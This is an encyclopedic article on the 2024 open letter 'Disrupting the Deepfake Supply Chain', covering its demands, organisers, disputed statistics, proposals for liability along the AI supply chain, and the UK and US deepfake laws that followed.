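# The 2024 Open Letter "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain" and the Laws That Followed

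## The letter, its organisers and its reception

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made with artificial intelligence that passes for a record of something real. The best-known kind puts a real person's face or voice into a scene that never happened. On 21 February 2024, a group around Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published an open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. The group wanted governments to create new criminal offences and to place legal duties on the companies whose software people use to make deepfakes. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent scientists in AI, were among the several hundred initial signatories.

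The United States and the United Kingdom have both passed laws on deepfakes since then, and parts of those laws look much like parts of the letter. This similarity doesn't prove that the letter influenced them, because legislators were already working on the problem, and the organisers themselves said they supported those efforts.

Their press release, PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024), cited three recent incidents. In late 2023, deepfake pornography of female students circulated at a high school in New Jersey. In January 2024, explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on social media. One picture drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reports, according to figures from The Verge quoted in Frazier's *Swift Justice?* (2024). The same month, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice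 discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* noted that US authorities had opened an investigation into the calls.

Critch's group put two kinds of harm under one definition, which does not fit both perfectly. The robocall could do its damage only if listeners believed the voice was Biden's, while a fake nude of a classmate hurts her whether or not anyone believes it is real.

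### The text of the letter

The letter defines deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos that are "non-consensual or grossly misleading" and that "a reasonable person would mistake as real". The definition excludes slight alterations to a picture or voice, and innocuous entertainment or satire that people can easily recognise as synthetic.

The "or" widens the definition considerably. A candidate who agrees to a faked video of himself and uses it to fool voters has still made a deepfake in this sense. The Hill printed the phrase with "and" in its newsletter, which would exclude that video. The second half of the definition could narrow it. If "mistake as real" means that viewers must actually be at risk of being fooled, a sexual fake labelled "AI" might fall outside, although the person in it has suffered much the same wrong. The drafters probably meant only that the fake has to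 look real, but a legislator copying the wording would have to choose between the two readings.

Three demands follow:

1. Governments should fully criminalise deepfake child pornography, "even when only fictional children are depicted".
2. Anyone who knowingly creates a harmful deepfake, or knowingly helps it to spread, should face criminal penalties.
3. Developers and distributors of software should have to stop their audio and visual products from producing harmful deepfakes, and should be liable if their preventive measures are "too easily circumvented".

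Lawyers and child-protection groups now mostly prefer the term child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to "child pornography". The letter's first demand covers fictional children, so it applies even to images with no identifiable victim and can't be justified by a particular child's lack of consent. The second demand applies only to people who act knowingly, so someone who forwards a fake in the honest belief that it is genuine would commit no offence. Under the third, a company could be liable for weak safeguards even if it neither intended nor noticed any particular deepfake. The letter doesn't define "harmful" or specify how weak safeguards must be for a company to be liable. Critch's group added that such laws, if wisely designed, need not be excessively burdensome for business.

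Below its demands, the letter gives eight reasons for them and cautions that not every signatory will share them all. The reasons include sexual abuse, fraud, elections, and the speed at which AI was making fakes cheap. The letter also warns of widespread confusion about what is real, and argues that a flood of synthetic entertainment would cut the tie between audiences and human performers while displacing the people whose work had trained the AI. The reason most relevant to the title is that, according to the letter, existing laws aimed at the people who make deepfakes work badly, partly because those people are often underage. The letter concludes that the whole supply chain should be held accountable for deepfakes, as it says is already the case for malware and child pornography.

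One of the eight is a technical proposal. A camera can hold a secret cryptographic key and, as it takes each photograph, compute a short digest of the image file and sign that digest with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can later recompute the digest and check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered even one pixel. Web browsers rely on similar signatures to confirm a site's identity. The proposal is for device manufacturers, software developers and media companies to work together to popularise these signatures, with open-source apps to check them.

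A seal of this kind authenticates genuine pictures but doesn't identify fake ones. A photograph without a seal may be forged or may come from an older camera, so the scheme becomes informative only once most cameras use it. It would help a newspaper decide whether to run a picture of a riot, but would do very little for the students in New Jersey. Companies were already joining C2PA, an industry standard for marking where content comes from, though The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy* described it as far from a solution. The letter did not include the seals in its three demands and left them to voluntary cooperation.

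### The statistics

The authors supported several of their reasons with large percentages, and some of these hold up better than others.

The letter's most widely repeated claim is that pornography makes up 98% of all deepfake videos online and that women are 99% of those targeted. The letter attributes both numbers to a single report. The 98% covers only videos, so it leaves out voice clones such as the Biden call and still pictures such as the Swift images, and it doesn't measure how common sexual deepfakes are among deepfakes of every kind. It is also easily misquoted. In the press release, Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, said that 98% of non-consensual deepfakes depict women and girls. She seems to have combined the two figures.

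The growth figures are worse, because the organisers gave two different ones for the same period. According to the letter, deepfake sexual content rose by 400% from 2022 to 2023, and the total number of deepfakes rose by 550% from 2019 to 2023. In their press release of the same day, the organisers put the rise in deepfake creation from 2019 to 2023 at 400%. A 550% rise means six and a half times as many deepfakes, while a 400% rise means five times as many. Most likely somebody applied the one-year figure for sexual content to the four-year period for all deepfakes. The confusion has continued since the campaign. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026), a law review article, repeated the 98% and put the growth in deepfake pornography videos at 464% "since 2019", which is suspiciously close to the "over 400%" that campaigners had given for a single year.

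The letter says that fraud "reportedly" rose by 3000% in 2023. The figure comes from Onfido (2023), a company that sells identity verification, which published it in an announcement that also launched its new Fraud Lab. Onfido had found 31 times as many deepfakes as before, a 3000% increase. Biometric Update's *Onfido releases 2024 Identity Fraud Report and launches Fraud Lab* described this as a rise in deepfake *attempts*, which may not have succeeded or caused any financial loss. A 31-fold rise from a very small number can also still be a small number, and less sophisticated kinds of fraud made up about 80% of all attacks in the same Onfido report. These limits don't cast doubt on the growth of deepfakes in 2023. But the campaign groups ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both repeated the 3000% as a rise in "deepfake fraud", without the letter's "reportedly", and Onfido's evidence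 doesn't support that claim.

### Who organised it

The press release lists Critch as lead author. He was working part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, and had spent most of the previous decade working on large-scale risks from AI. He was also a cofounder of OpenLetter.net, which hosted the letter and issued the release. The site is a project of Survival and Flourishing Corp, a public benefit corporation (a company with a social purpose written into its charter) funded by Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, who also signed the letter.

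The organisers credited the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab and the Center for AI Safety with helping to prepare or promote the letter. They also credited the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI with promoting it through email campaigns. These three belonged to a wider coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which had its own website.

ControlAI, an AI policy group, may have done more than promote the letter. It published a post with the same title on 31 January, three weeks before the letter. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) opens its case with the words "Deepfakes are a growing threat to society", as the letter does. Both texts demand obligations "throughout the supply chain", and both define deepfakes by reference to a reasonable person. Either the letter borrowed from the post or both came from a common draft.

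The two texts still differ in substance. ControlAI defined deepfakes by lack of consent alone, whereas the letter's definition says "non-consensual or grossly misleading". ControlAI also wanted victims to have a right to sue for damages, which the letter doesn't mention, but did not mention fictional children. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a policy paper published the same month, set out ControlAI's fuller scheme.

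ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute give different accounts of who led the wider campaign. ControlAI lists among its achievements that it "spearheaded" the global coalition, mostly of organisations outside the AI risk world. On its project page, *Combatting Deepfakes*, the institute writes that "we launched" the campaign in February 2024, and it lists ControlAI among the supporters. The accounts could both be true if ControlAI recruited the partners and the institute ran the public launch, but neither organisation explains how they divided the work. The partners included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, the student movement Encode Justice, and Equality Now.

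### Signatures and press coverage

The organisers announced more than 300 signatories on 21 February, but the Reuters reporter Tong (2024) wrote in *‘AI godfather’, others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter* that the number was already above 400 by that morning. On 23 February, Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported more than 850, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio co-signs statement calling for new laws to combat deepfakes* reported more than 900 the same week. A copy of the letter's page from January 2026 lists 1,655, so more than half of the signatures arrived within days of the announcement. Under the procedure that OpenLetter.net now describes, signatures appear immediately and other signers review them afterwards, so the count can include signatures that nobody has checked yet.

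Besides Bengio and Russell, the broad list of signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. Two former presidents of Estonia also signed, as did researchers at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The third demand might well have applied to both companies.

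Buolamwini's name was removed from the list of signatories within the day. The press release had named her second among the prominent signatories and included a long statement from her strongly supporting the criminalisation of deepfake CSAM and non-consensual deepfake pornography of adults. The Verge also counted her as a signatory in a short item, *Calls for regulating AI deepfakes are growing*. By 18:50 GMT on 21 February, Reuters had updated its story to record her removal after publication. The story gave no reason. Her statement did not mention liability for software developers, but it would be guesswork to infer that she objected to it.

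Reporters mostly restated the letter's demands, but several outlets shortened the third. Reuters, Bloomberg Government and BetaKit reported that developers would have to prevent their products from making harmful deepfakes, but omitted that developers would be liable if users could easily get around their safeguards. The Verge and The Hill included this liability, which is the part of the demand with the most consequences for companies.

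This coverage included little open opposition. BetaKit noted that others in Canada's technology sector were arguing that same week for faster adoption of AI. The Verge's writer doubted that the letter would achieve much, since open letters rarely influence regulation, but thought AI was a fraught enough issue that some lawmakers might listen. Bloomberg Government reported that no federal statute in the United States targeted deepfakes at the time.

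### Why people worried about extinction campaigned on deepfakes

Many of the organisers were known for a different concern, that advanced AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Critch's statement in the press release addressed only deepfakes, which he called "a huge threat to human society" that was already harming individuals, communities and democracy. The letter has only two sentences on the wider risks of AI: many experts have warned that AI could do significant harm to humanity if people don't handle it responsibly, and AI's ability to imitate real humans compounds its impact.

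Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, was much more explicit about the strategy. He went to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 to speak about deepfakes, and explained his reasoning in an interview, TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. He argued that a law against deepfakes was within reach because nearly everyone agrees they are bad. He also thought that, with both deepfakes and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks), it was useless to punish only the end user, because the people who build and distribute the technology create the danger and bear none of the consequences. If society learned to hold the whole supply chain liable for deepfakes, he reasoned, it could do the same for artificial general intelligence. In the same interview he called for an international cap on the computing power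 used to train AI, and he described both proposals as first steps.

ControlAI also took the deepfake campaign to legislators. It counts 64 supporters in the UK from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, and cites a motion in the Scottish Parliament that mentioned the group by name. The supporters include Harriet Harman and John McDonnell of Labour and the Conservatives Sir Robert Buckland and Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge. The *Campaign Statement* they endorsed is a few sentences long and declares that legal liability must cover the production of deepfakes as well as their dissemination, and must reach those who produce the technology. ControlAI offered MPs a drafted amendment to attach to another bill and a complete draft of a Private Member's Bill, which an individual member introduces without the government. It also drafted a US bill. Its list of results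 includes these drafts but does not mention any legislator introducing one.

The Future of Life Institute continued with legal analysis for some months, while ControlAI moved on. The institute's *Evaluation of Deepfakes Proposals in Congress* (2024) compared the leading American bills that May. Gabriel Alfour, who according to Clearer Thinking founded Conjecture with Leahy and advises ControlAI, described ControlAI's early work in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), two years to the day after the letter. He wrote that ControlAI began with short-lived campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise". It then raised money for sustained work on extinction risk from superintelligence, and by early 2026 it had the support of 112 UK lawmakers for that cause, compared with 64 for the deepfakes campaign.

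Some readers of Alfour's post were glad that the deepfake campaign had ended. One, whom Alfour addressed as Habryka, called it misleading and its statistics "extremely cherry-picked", and guessed that ControlAI had never thought deepfakes especially terrible and mainly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone, and said most people find non-consensual sexual fakes morally abhorrent and would want action on them whatever they thought about extinction. The criticism of the statistics was fair, at least for the 3000% figure. The charge of bad faith is harder to sustain. Leahy had told a national magazine a month before the letter came out that deepfakes were the first step towards something bigger, and someone can believe that and still want the fakes stopped for their own sake.

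## How liability along the supply chain was meant to work

The letter's third demand is a single sentence that doesn't specify which companies would owe which duties or how a company could protect itself from lawsuits. ControlAI had already worked out much more of this in *Combatting deepfakes*, where Miotti and Wasil divided the supply chain into four links and proposed a duty for each. The paper is the fullest version of the idea to come out of the campaign, though signing the letter did not mean endorsing the paper.

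### The four links

Model developers train the AI systems that generate images, video or voices. Miotti and Wasil thought only a few major groups could do this, such as OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney, though they also named DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap, which specialise in deepfakes. A developer would have to take reasonable steps to stop its model from making sexual or fraudulent fakes, such as weakening its ability to produce them or training it to refuse. The developer would also have to show that users can't easily get around these measures, and guarantee that its training data contained nothing illegal. Researchers had recently found CSAM in LAION-5B, a dataset that many developers had used to train image models. The organisation behind the dataset withdrew it voluntarily, but Miotti and Wasil wanted the law to require such withdrawals.

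Model providers give users access to a model. OpenAI does this for its own models, while the code-hosting site GitHub and the forum MrDeepFakes offered tools that other people had built. A provider would have to monitor use, detect people trying to make deepfakes and block them. It might also require verified accounts. All this is feasible if the model stays on the provider's servers and users access it through an application programming interface (API), but impossible if they download the model.

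Compute providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out the processors that train and run models, would have the same duty to monitor. The paper's example is Civitai, which lost its computing resources after researchers found sexual material involving children in one of its datasets. Miotti and Wasil named Amazon as the supplier, but the article they cited is about another company, OctoML, ending its partnership with Civitai. This makes it hard to tell which company should have been monitoring Civitai.

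The person who makes the deepfake is the last link in the chain and would face both criminal penalties and civil claims. Unlike the letter, the paper doesn't limit this liability to people who act knowingly. It adds little on social media platforms because the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 already required them to deal with illegal content.

Companies in the first three links of the supply chain would be liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable precautions, whatever the company intended. A company that took those precautions would not be liable even if somebody made a deepfake anyway. Normally the victim has to prove negligence. Miotti and Wasil wrote that companies "must show" what they had done, which, taken literally, would move the burden of proof to the company. They didn't discuss this change, but it would matter a great deal to a victim who has never seen the company's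 internal tests.

### Why start with the suppliers

The main argument for supplier liability is that a few companies supply the technology and billions of people can use it, so a rule for suppliers has far fewer targets. Such a rule also takes effect earlier, because police can pursue a creator only once the fake exists and they know who made it. In the New Jersey school case, the victims reportedly didn't know who had made the pictures.

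Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. They argued that people who make deepfakes are hard to identify and often have no money to pay damages, while a federal statute known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In their view, the companies that build the tools can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. They proposed that courts treat an unsafe generator as a defectively designed product, meaning one that lacks a safety measure worth its cost, and said this would not require a new statute. They compared a company that builds one to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground. They also acknowledged two obstacles. A third party makes the fake, and courts seldom award product-liability damages for emotional harm without physical injury.

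ControlAI's paper relies on comparisons with other industries. Banks must verify their customers' identities, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and Miotti and Wasil wanted model and compute providers to make similar checks. This comparison works fairly well for a company with an API, because it has accounts and records much as a bank does. They also cited the rule that GPS chips must stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them in weapons. But an image model has no way to measure consent as a chip measures speed.

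The paper also compares its approach to how society handles malware and CSAM, but doesn't explain how responsibility is divided in either case. CSAM is illegal regardless of consent, so a company that finds it knows it is illegal. A nude image of an adult may be lawful or abusive depending on whether that person consented, which the company can't tell from the image. The comparison therefore supports strict duties for sexual images of children much better than for all deepfakes.

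### The Biden robocall

Miotti and Wasil used the fake Biden call as an example within weeks. Later investigations identified most of the supply chain behind it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks in the United States, set out the details in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January. The acquaintance ran it through ElevenLabs voice software and sent back two versions by 10:13, for which he received $150. Kramer had Voice Broadcasting make the calls using equipment from Life Corp, a company under the same ownership, and Lingo Telecom put some of them onto the phone network. The next evening 9,581 calls went out, with a caller ID showing the household number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

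Kramer's largest penalty, a $6 million FCC fine, was for the false caller ID, which would have been illegal whatever the message said, even without the fake voice. The FCC didn't accuse him or Lingo of breaking the federal restrictions on robocalls (Inside Global Tech, 2024). In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). The League of Women Voters and three voters also brought a civil suit, which Kramer never answered. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) advised the judge to find him liable under voting-rights, robocall and state election law, and to award each of the three voters $7,500.

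The phone companies faced consequences too. Lingo paid $1 million. The law firm Baker Botts explains that Lingo had certified the caller ID as verified when, according to the FCC, it had not independently checked whether the callers had the right to use the number. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corp settled with the plaintiffs and agreed to adopt a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters' case summary. ElevenLabs, which was not a defendant, suspended the user's account within days, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024).

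Under ControlAI's proposal, Kramer would have faced criminal and civil liability for the deepfake itself, and prosecutors wouldn't have needed to fit his conduct into older election offences. Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the recording, would be a harder case. "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it," he said (Fortune, 2024). He also said he had thought Kramer worked for Biden. The paper would make him liable as a creator, but under the letter's second demand he could argue that he didn't know the fake was harmful.

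ElevenLabs would have been liable only if it was negligent. It kept records that let it trace and suspend the user, but it did so only after the calls. A court would have had to decide whether a reasonable company in January 2024 would have let a customer clone a sitting president's voice without checking for permission. ElevenLabs's computing provider could have faced a similar but much weaker claim, since it would have had to spot a single short recording among all of ElevenLabs's work.

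Lingo's case is the best evidence that this type of duty can work. Lingo had a specific duty to check that the caller was entitled to the number, and the regulator could tell whether it had done so. A duty to "take reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes" is much vaguer. The public may not care about the difference. In *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes*, Cumming (2024) cited polling in which 66% of respondents supported holding ElevenLabs liable for the robocall and 14% opposed it. Cumming was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for such liability.

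### Why the campaign rejected purpose tests

Lawmakers regulating tools often choose a purpose test, which covers a tool only if somebody made, adapted or supplied it for the forbidden use. The UK's Criminal Justice Bill, then before Parliament, took a related approach and would have covered people who created equipment intending to enable intimate-image offences. Miotti and Wasil objected that a company could escape liability by saying it only wanted to help people edit pictures of consenting adults, even if most of its users were doing something else.

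The Future of Life Institute's *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024) raised the same objection to the No AI FRAUD Act, an American bill that would have made suppliers of a "personalized cloning service" liable only if the service's "primary purpose or function" was to produce replicas of particular people. The institute pointed out that generative AI systems usually have many purposes, so a general image generator would be exempt however often people abused it. It proposed covering any tool that could make such replicas "without extraordinary effort". It also wanted to replace the bill's requirement of actual knowledge with "knows or should have known", because requiring actual knowledge gives companies a reason not to look for abuse. Finally, it proposed applying the $50,000 minimum damages to each injured person, so that a supplier couldn't treat thousands of victims as one violation.

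These amendments go further than negligence because they contain no defence for a company that takes every reasonable precaution but whose product someone can still misuse without extraordinary effort. The institute used a negligence standard elsewhere in the same document. Its amendment to the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act would let victims sue a developer that "intentionally or negligently failed to implement reasonable measures". This wording is better because it penalises carelessness and gives companies a reason to invest in safeguards.

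The campaign also considered criminal liability for companies. The day after the letter appeared, the institute published *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe* on its website. In it, Tsalidis (2024) argued that the EU's directive on violence against women could make model developers criminally accountable for sexual deepfakes.

### Objections

Critics paid little attention to the letter's liability demand. The most developed objections address similar American bills, the No AI FRAUD Act and an early draft of the NO FAKES Act, but some also apply to the letter.

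One objection is that the maker of a general-purpose tool shouldn't be responsible for what people do with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, noted that nobody holds Adobe liable when someone uses Photoshop to suggest that a president can't read. It thought even the "primary purpose" test was loose enough that it might cover an iPhone. Valases, writing for a project at George Washington University, had the same worry about cameras. The Future of Life Institute's amendment would make this problem worse, because a phone can produce a digital picture of an identified person without extraordinary effort.

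The campaign replies that AI is different because it makes realistic fakes trivial to produce in large numbers. That is a good reason to regulate AI generators separately, but then the law has to define them separately. Valases suggested distinguishing them from cameras by covering tools that need little from a person beyond instructions and excluding those that merely assist someone's own creative decisions. But he also kept the bill's "primary purpose" test, so his definition would still leave out the general image generators that the institute wanted to cover.

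Free speech is a more serious difficulty in the United States, where the First Amendment protects much false speech. Valases argued that the No AI FRAUD Act would probably face strict scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it. EFF expected websites to filter aggressively or stop hosting users' material to avoid lawsuits. An AI developer might likewise refuse every request that names a politician. ControlAI excluded satire, memes and parody from its definition in *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, but a cautious company may still block them along with fraudulent material.

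Miotti and Wasil answered that copyright and defamation law already restrict speech while leaving room for parody and comment. But one of their precedents does little to support suing ElevenLabs over a deepfake of a president. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Carelessness, which is enough for negligence, would not meet that standard, though a court might treat a software company differently from a speaker. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues were more cautious about political deepfakes, doubting that courts would recognise a duty of care when the injury is to democracy and not to a particular person. The case for liability is strongest for sexual deepfakes, which have an obvious victim and much less value as speech.

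Companies could also fairly complain that they wouldn't know what the law required. The letter's test is "too easily circumvented", the ControlAI paper's is "reasonable" steps, and the Future of Life Institute's is "extraordinary effort". A safeguard that takes a skilled person an afternoon to defeat might pass the first two and fail the third. Courts apply vague standards of care to cars and medicines, but they have decades of cases and technical standards to help them.

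Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues proposed more concrete rules, under which a generator of sexual images should keep each image traceable to its creator and shouldn't let users upload a photograph of a real person as the starting point. A company that followed such rules would be safe from liability. The upload rule would help the New Jersey students more than Taylor Swift, because a model may be able to generate her likeness from her name alone but is unlikely to be able to generate theirs without a photograph.

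### Watermarks and open-weight models

Some lawmakers preferred watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated material so that software can recognise it later. Miotti and Wasil considered this inadequate because a label doesn't undo the harm of a sexual fake, and because researchers at Harvard had shown that attackers can remove watermarks. The first objection is decisive for such images. The second holds watermarks to too high a standard, since the Harvard team was concerned with a determined adversary, and few of the safeguards that ControlAI wanted from developers would stop such an attacker either.

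Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues wanted watermarks for another purpose, to identify the user who made the image. They expected such a mark to deter most teenagers, even though an expert could remove it. This seems right for casual abuse, but it depends on the company knowing who its users are.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, can't monitor users, close their accounts or repair a safeguard after release. Miotti and Wasil wrote that under their proposal malicious users would be able to reach deepfake technology only through APIs. Nobody could then openly release a model capable of making convincing fakes, which is a much bigger demand than the letter's assurance about burdens on business suggests. The proposal would also come too late for existing open-weight models, because, as Miotti and Wasil acknowledged, nobody can withdraw software that people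 have already downloaded.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues tried to allow for open release. A developer could meet its duty by using a licence that forbids removing the safeguards, and anyone who removed them could be liable instead. They added that altering the code takes some expertise, which would discourage most people. But once one person has removed the safeguards and put the altered model behind a website, a fourteen-year-old can use it without any expertise, and the website's operator becomes a more practical target than the original developer.

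## Criminal penalties for making and sharing deepfakes

The letter's first two demands concern criminal penalties for people who make and share deepfakes. Much of this was already law by February 2024. Most of the new law since then covers sexual images, and very little of it addresses fraud or elections.

### Sexual images of children

The United Kingdom had met the letter's first demand almost completely before the letter was published. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child. In 1994 Parliament extended the Act to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The Act applies if the person shown looks like a child, even if no real child exists. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 bans possession of obscene drawings, cartoons and other images of children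 that don't look like photographs, and it expressly includes imaginary children.

The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse images was already illegal, but identifies a small gap in the law on "paedophile manuals". The 2015 offence of possessing one excluded pseudo-photographs, so it didn't cover written guides to generating abuse images with AI. In March 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, found a guide that people were sharing widely on dark-web forums. The new Act amends the offence to cover these guides.

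The law didn't stop the images. The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385% according to the factsheet. That implies 13 videos the year before, so the percentage mostly reflects the small starting number, but 3,443 videos is still a serious problem.

American law can't go as far. In 1996 Congress banned any sexual image that "appears to be" of a minor, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that child pornography law exists to protect the children used in making the images, and that a wholly virtual image involves no such child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower statute, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, which covers obscene images of fictional children. Broadly, an image is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sex in a patently offensive way and has no serious artistic,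 scientific or other value.

A separate federal provision covers images altered to show an identifiable real child in sexually explicit conduct. *Ashcroft* left it in place, and several appeals courts have since upheld it. So Bloomberg Government's 2024 statement that no federal laws targeted deepfakes was true only for deepfakes of adults. Real children still weren't fully protected, because a picture can show a child naked without showing "sexually explicit conduct" as the statute defines it. This is probably true of some of the fake nudes that teenagers make of their classmates.

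In May 2024, federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children who didn't exist, and with sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 the judge let the production and distribution charges proceed but dismissed the possession charge on constitutional grounds, because *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) allows people to keep obscene material in their own homes. The Supreme Court has made an exception for pornography involving real children, but the judge didn't extend it to fictional ones. The government appealed.

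Enough Abuse, a child-protection group, counted 45 states with laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025, and more than half of those laws dated from 2024 or 2025. Texas went about as far as the letter proposed, with a 2025 statute that makes it a crime to possess obscene material that appears to show a child, whether the image is a photograph, a cartoon or the output of an AI model. Someone who kept such images privately at home could raise the defence that worked for Anderegg.

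An American legislature therefore can't "fully" criminalise images of fictional children while these precedents stand. It can punish people who produce or distribute obscene images, but it's doubtful that it can punish private possession, and it can't ban realistic images that aren't obscene. Prosecutors have one promising argument for revisiting *Ashcroft*, which rested on the assumption that no child suffered in the making of a virtual image. That assumption looks weaker if the model that generated the image was trained on photographs of real abuse, like those that researchers found in the LAION-5B dataset.

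### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main American change for adult victims is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It created the first federal crime covering sexual deepfakes of adults, though some states had acted much earlier. Virginia, for example, extended its law on non-consensual intimate images to fabricated ones in 2019.

The Act makes it an offence to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" online. This is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that:

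- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially what the image shows;
- the image is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or did cause it.

Publishing a nude or sexually explicit deepfake of a minor is a crime if the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse anyone sexually. Because the offense includes nudity, it covers many of the fakes circulated in schools that the child pornography statutes may not. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime.

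The letter's second demand was for penalties for anyone who knowingly creates a harmful deepfake, but the Act does not go that far. Under the Act, making a sexual deepfake of someone is not an offence unless the maker publishes it or threatens to. The Act also creates no separate offence of facilitating the spread of a deepfake, though prosecutors can use the general federal law on aiding and abetting.

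The first conviction came in April 2026. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, had harassed many women with messages that included real and AI-generated nude images of them, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026). Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that he had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, and had made more than 700 images to post on a site dedicated to child sexual abuse material. Experts consulted for the article warned that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

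Strahler received 15 years in prison. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices. Much of the sentence probably came from older offences, so it makes the new Act look harsher than it is. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, an offence that dates from 2003 and carries five to 20 years. Under the new Act, he faced up to three years for each image of a child he distributed, according to Daily Citizen's *Feds Convict First Person for Crimes Under ‘Take It Down’ Act*. A man who had harassed only adults in this way would have faced far less.

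The Justice Department has also used the Act against websites. It seized CFAKE.com and other domains that published fake nudes of famous women, as it announced in *United States Seizes Domain Names*. The government can seize such domains without finding and convicting each person who uploaded an image.

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, names her as the original sponsor in the House. Cruz said the idea came from the family of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who struggled for months to get fake nudes that a classmate had made of her off Snapchat. Francesca Mani, one of the students in the New Jersey case that the letter's organisers cited, also campaigned for the bill. Melania Trump then took it up, and the House passed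 it by 409 votes to 2.

The bill's closest connection to the letter is the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a campaign partner that also supported the bill. But more than a hundred organisations supported it, and the union had been working to protect its members from digital replicas for some time. The cases of Berry and Mani gave the sponsors sufficient reason to act, and neither the letter nor its organisers had brought those cases to light.

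The DEFIANCE Act would let the person in a sexual deepfake sue whoever knowingly made it with intent to disclose it, solicited it or distributed it, but would not create a crime. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected to assault, stalking or harassment. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham led the group that introduced the bill on 30 January 2024, days after the Taylor Swift images spread and three weeks before the letter appeared. The Senate passed it that July, but it died in the House. In January 2026 the Senate passed a new version without opposition and sent it to the House, where Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the lead sponsor.

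### Creating and requesting a fake in the UK

Sharing a sexual deepfake became a crime in England and Wales three weeks before the letter came out. From 31 January 2024, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share, without the person's consent, an image that shows "or appears to show" them in an intimate state. According to McNamara's *Sharing Images Without Consent (UK)*, the maximum sentence is six months in prison, or two years if the sharer wanted to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification. Threatening to share such an image also carries up to two years.

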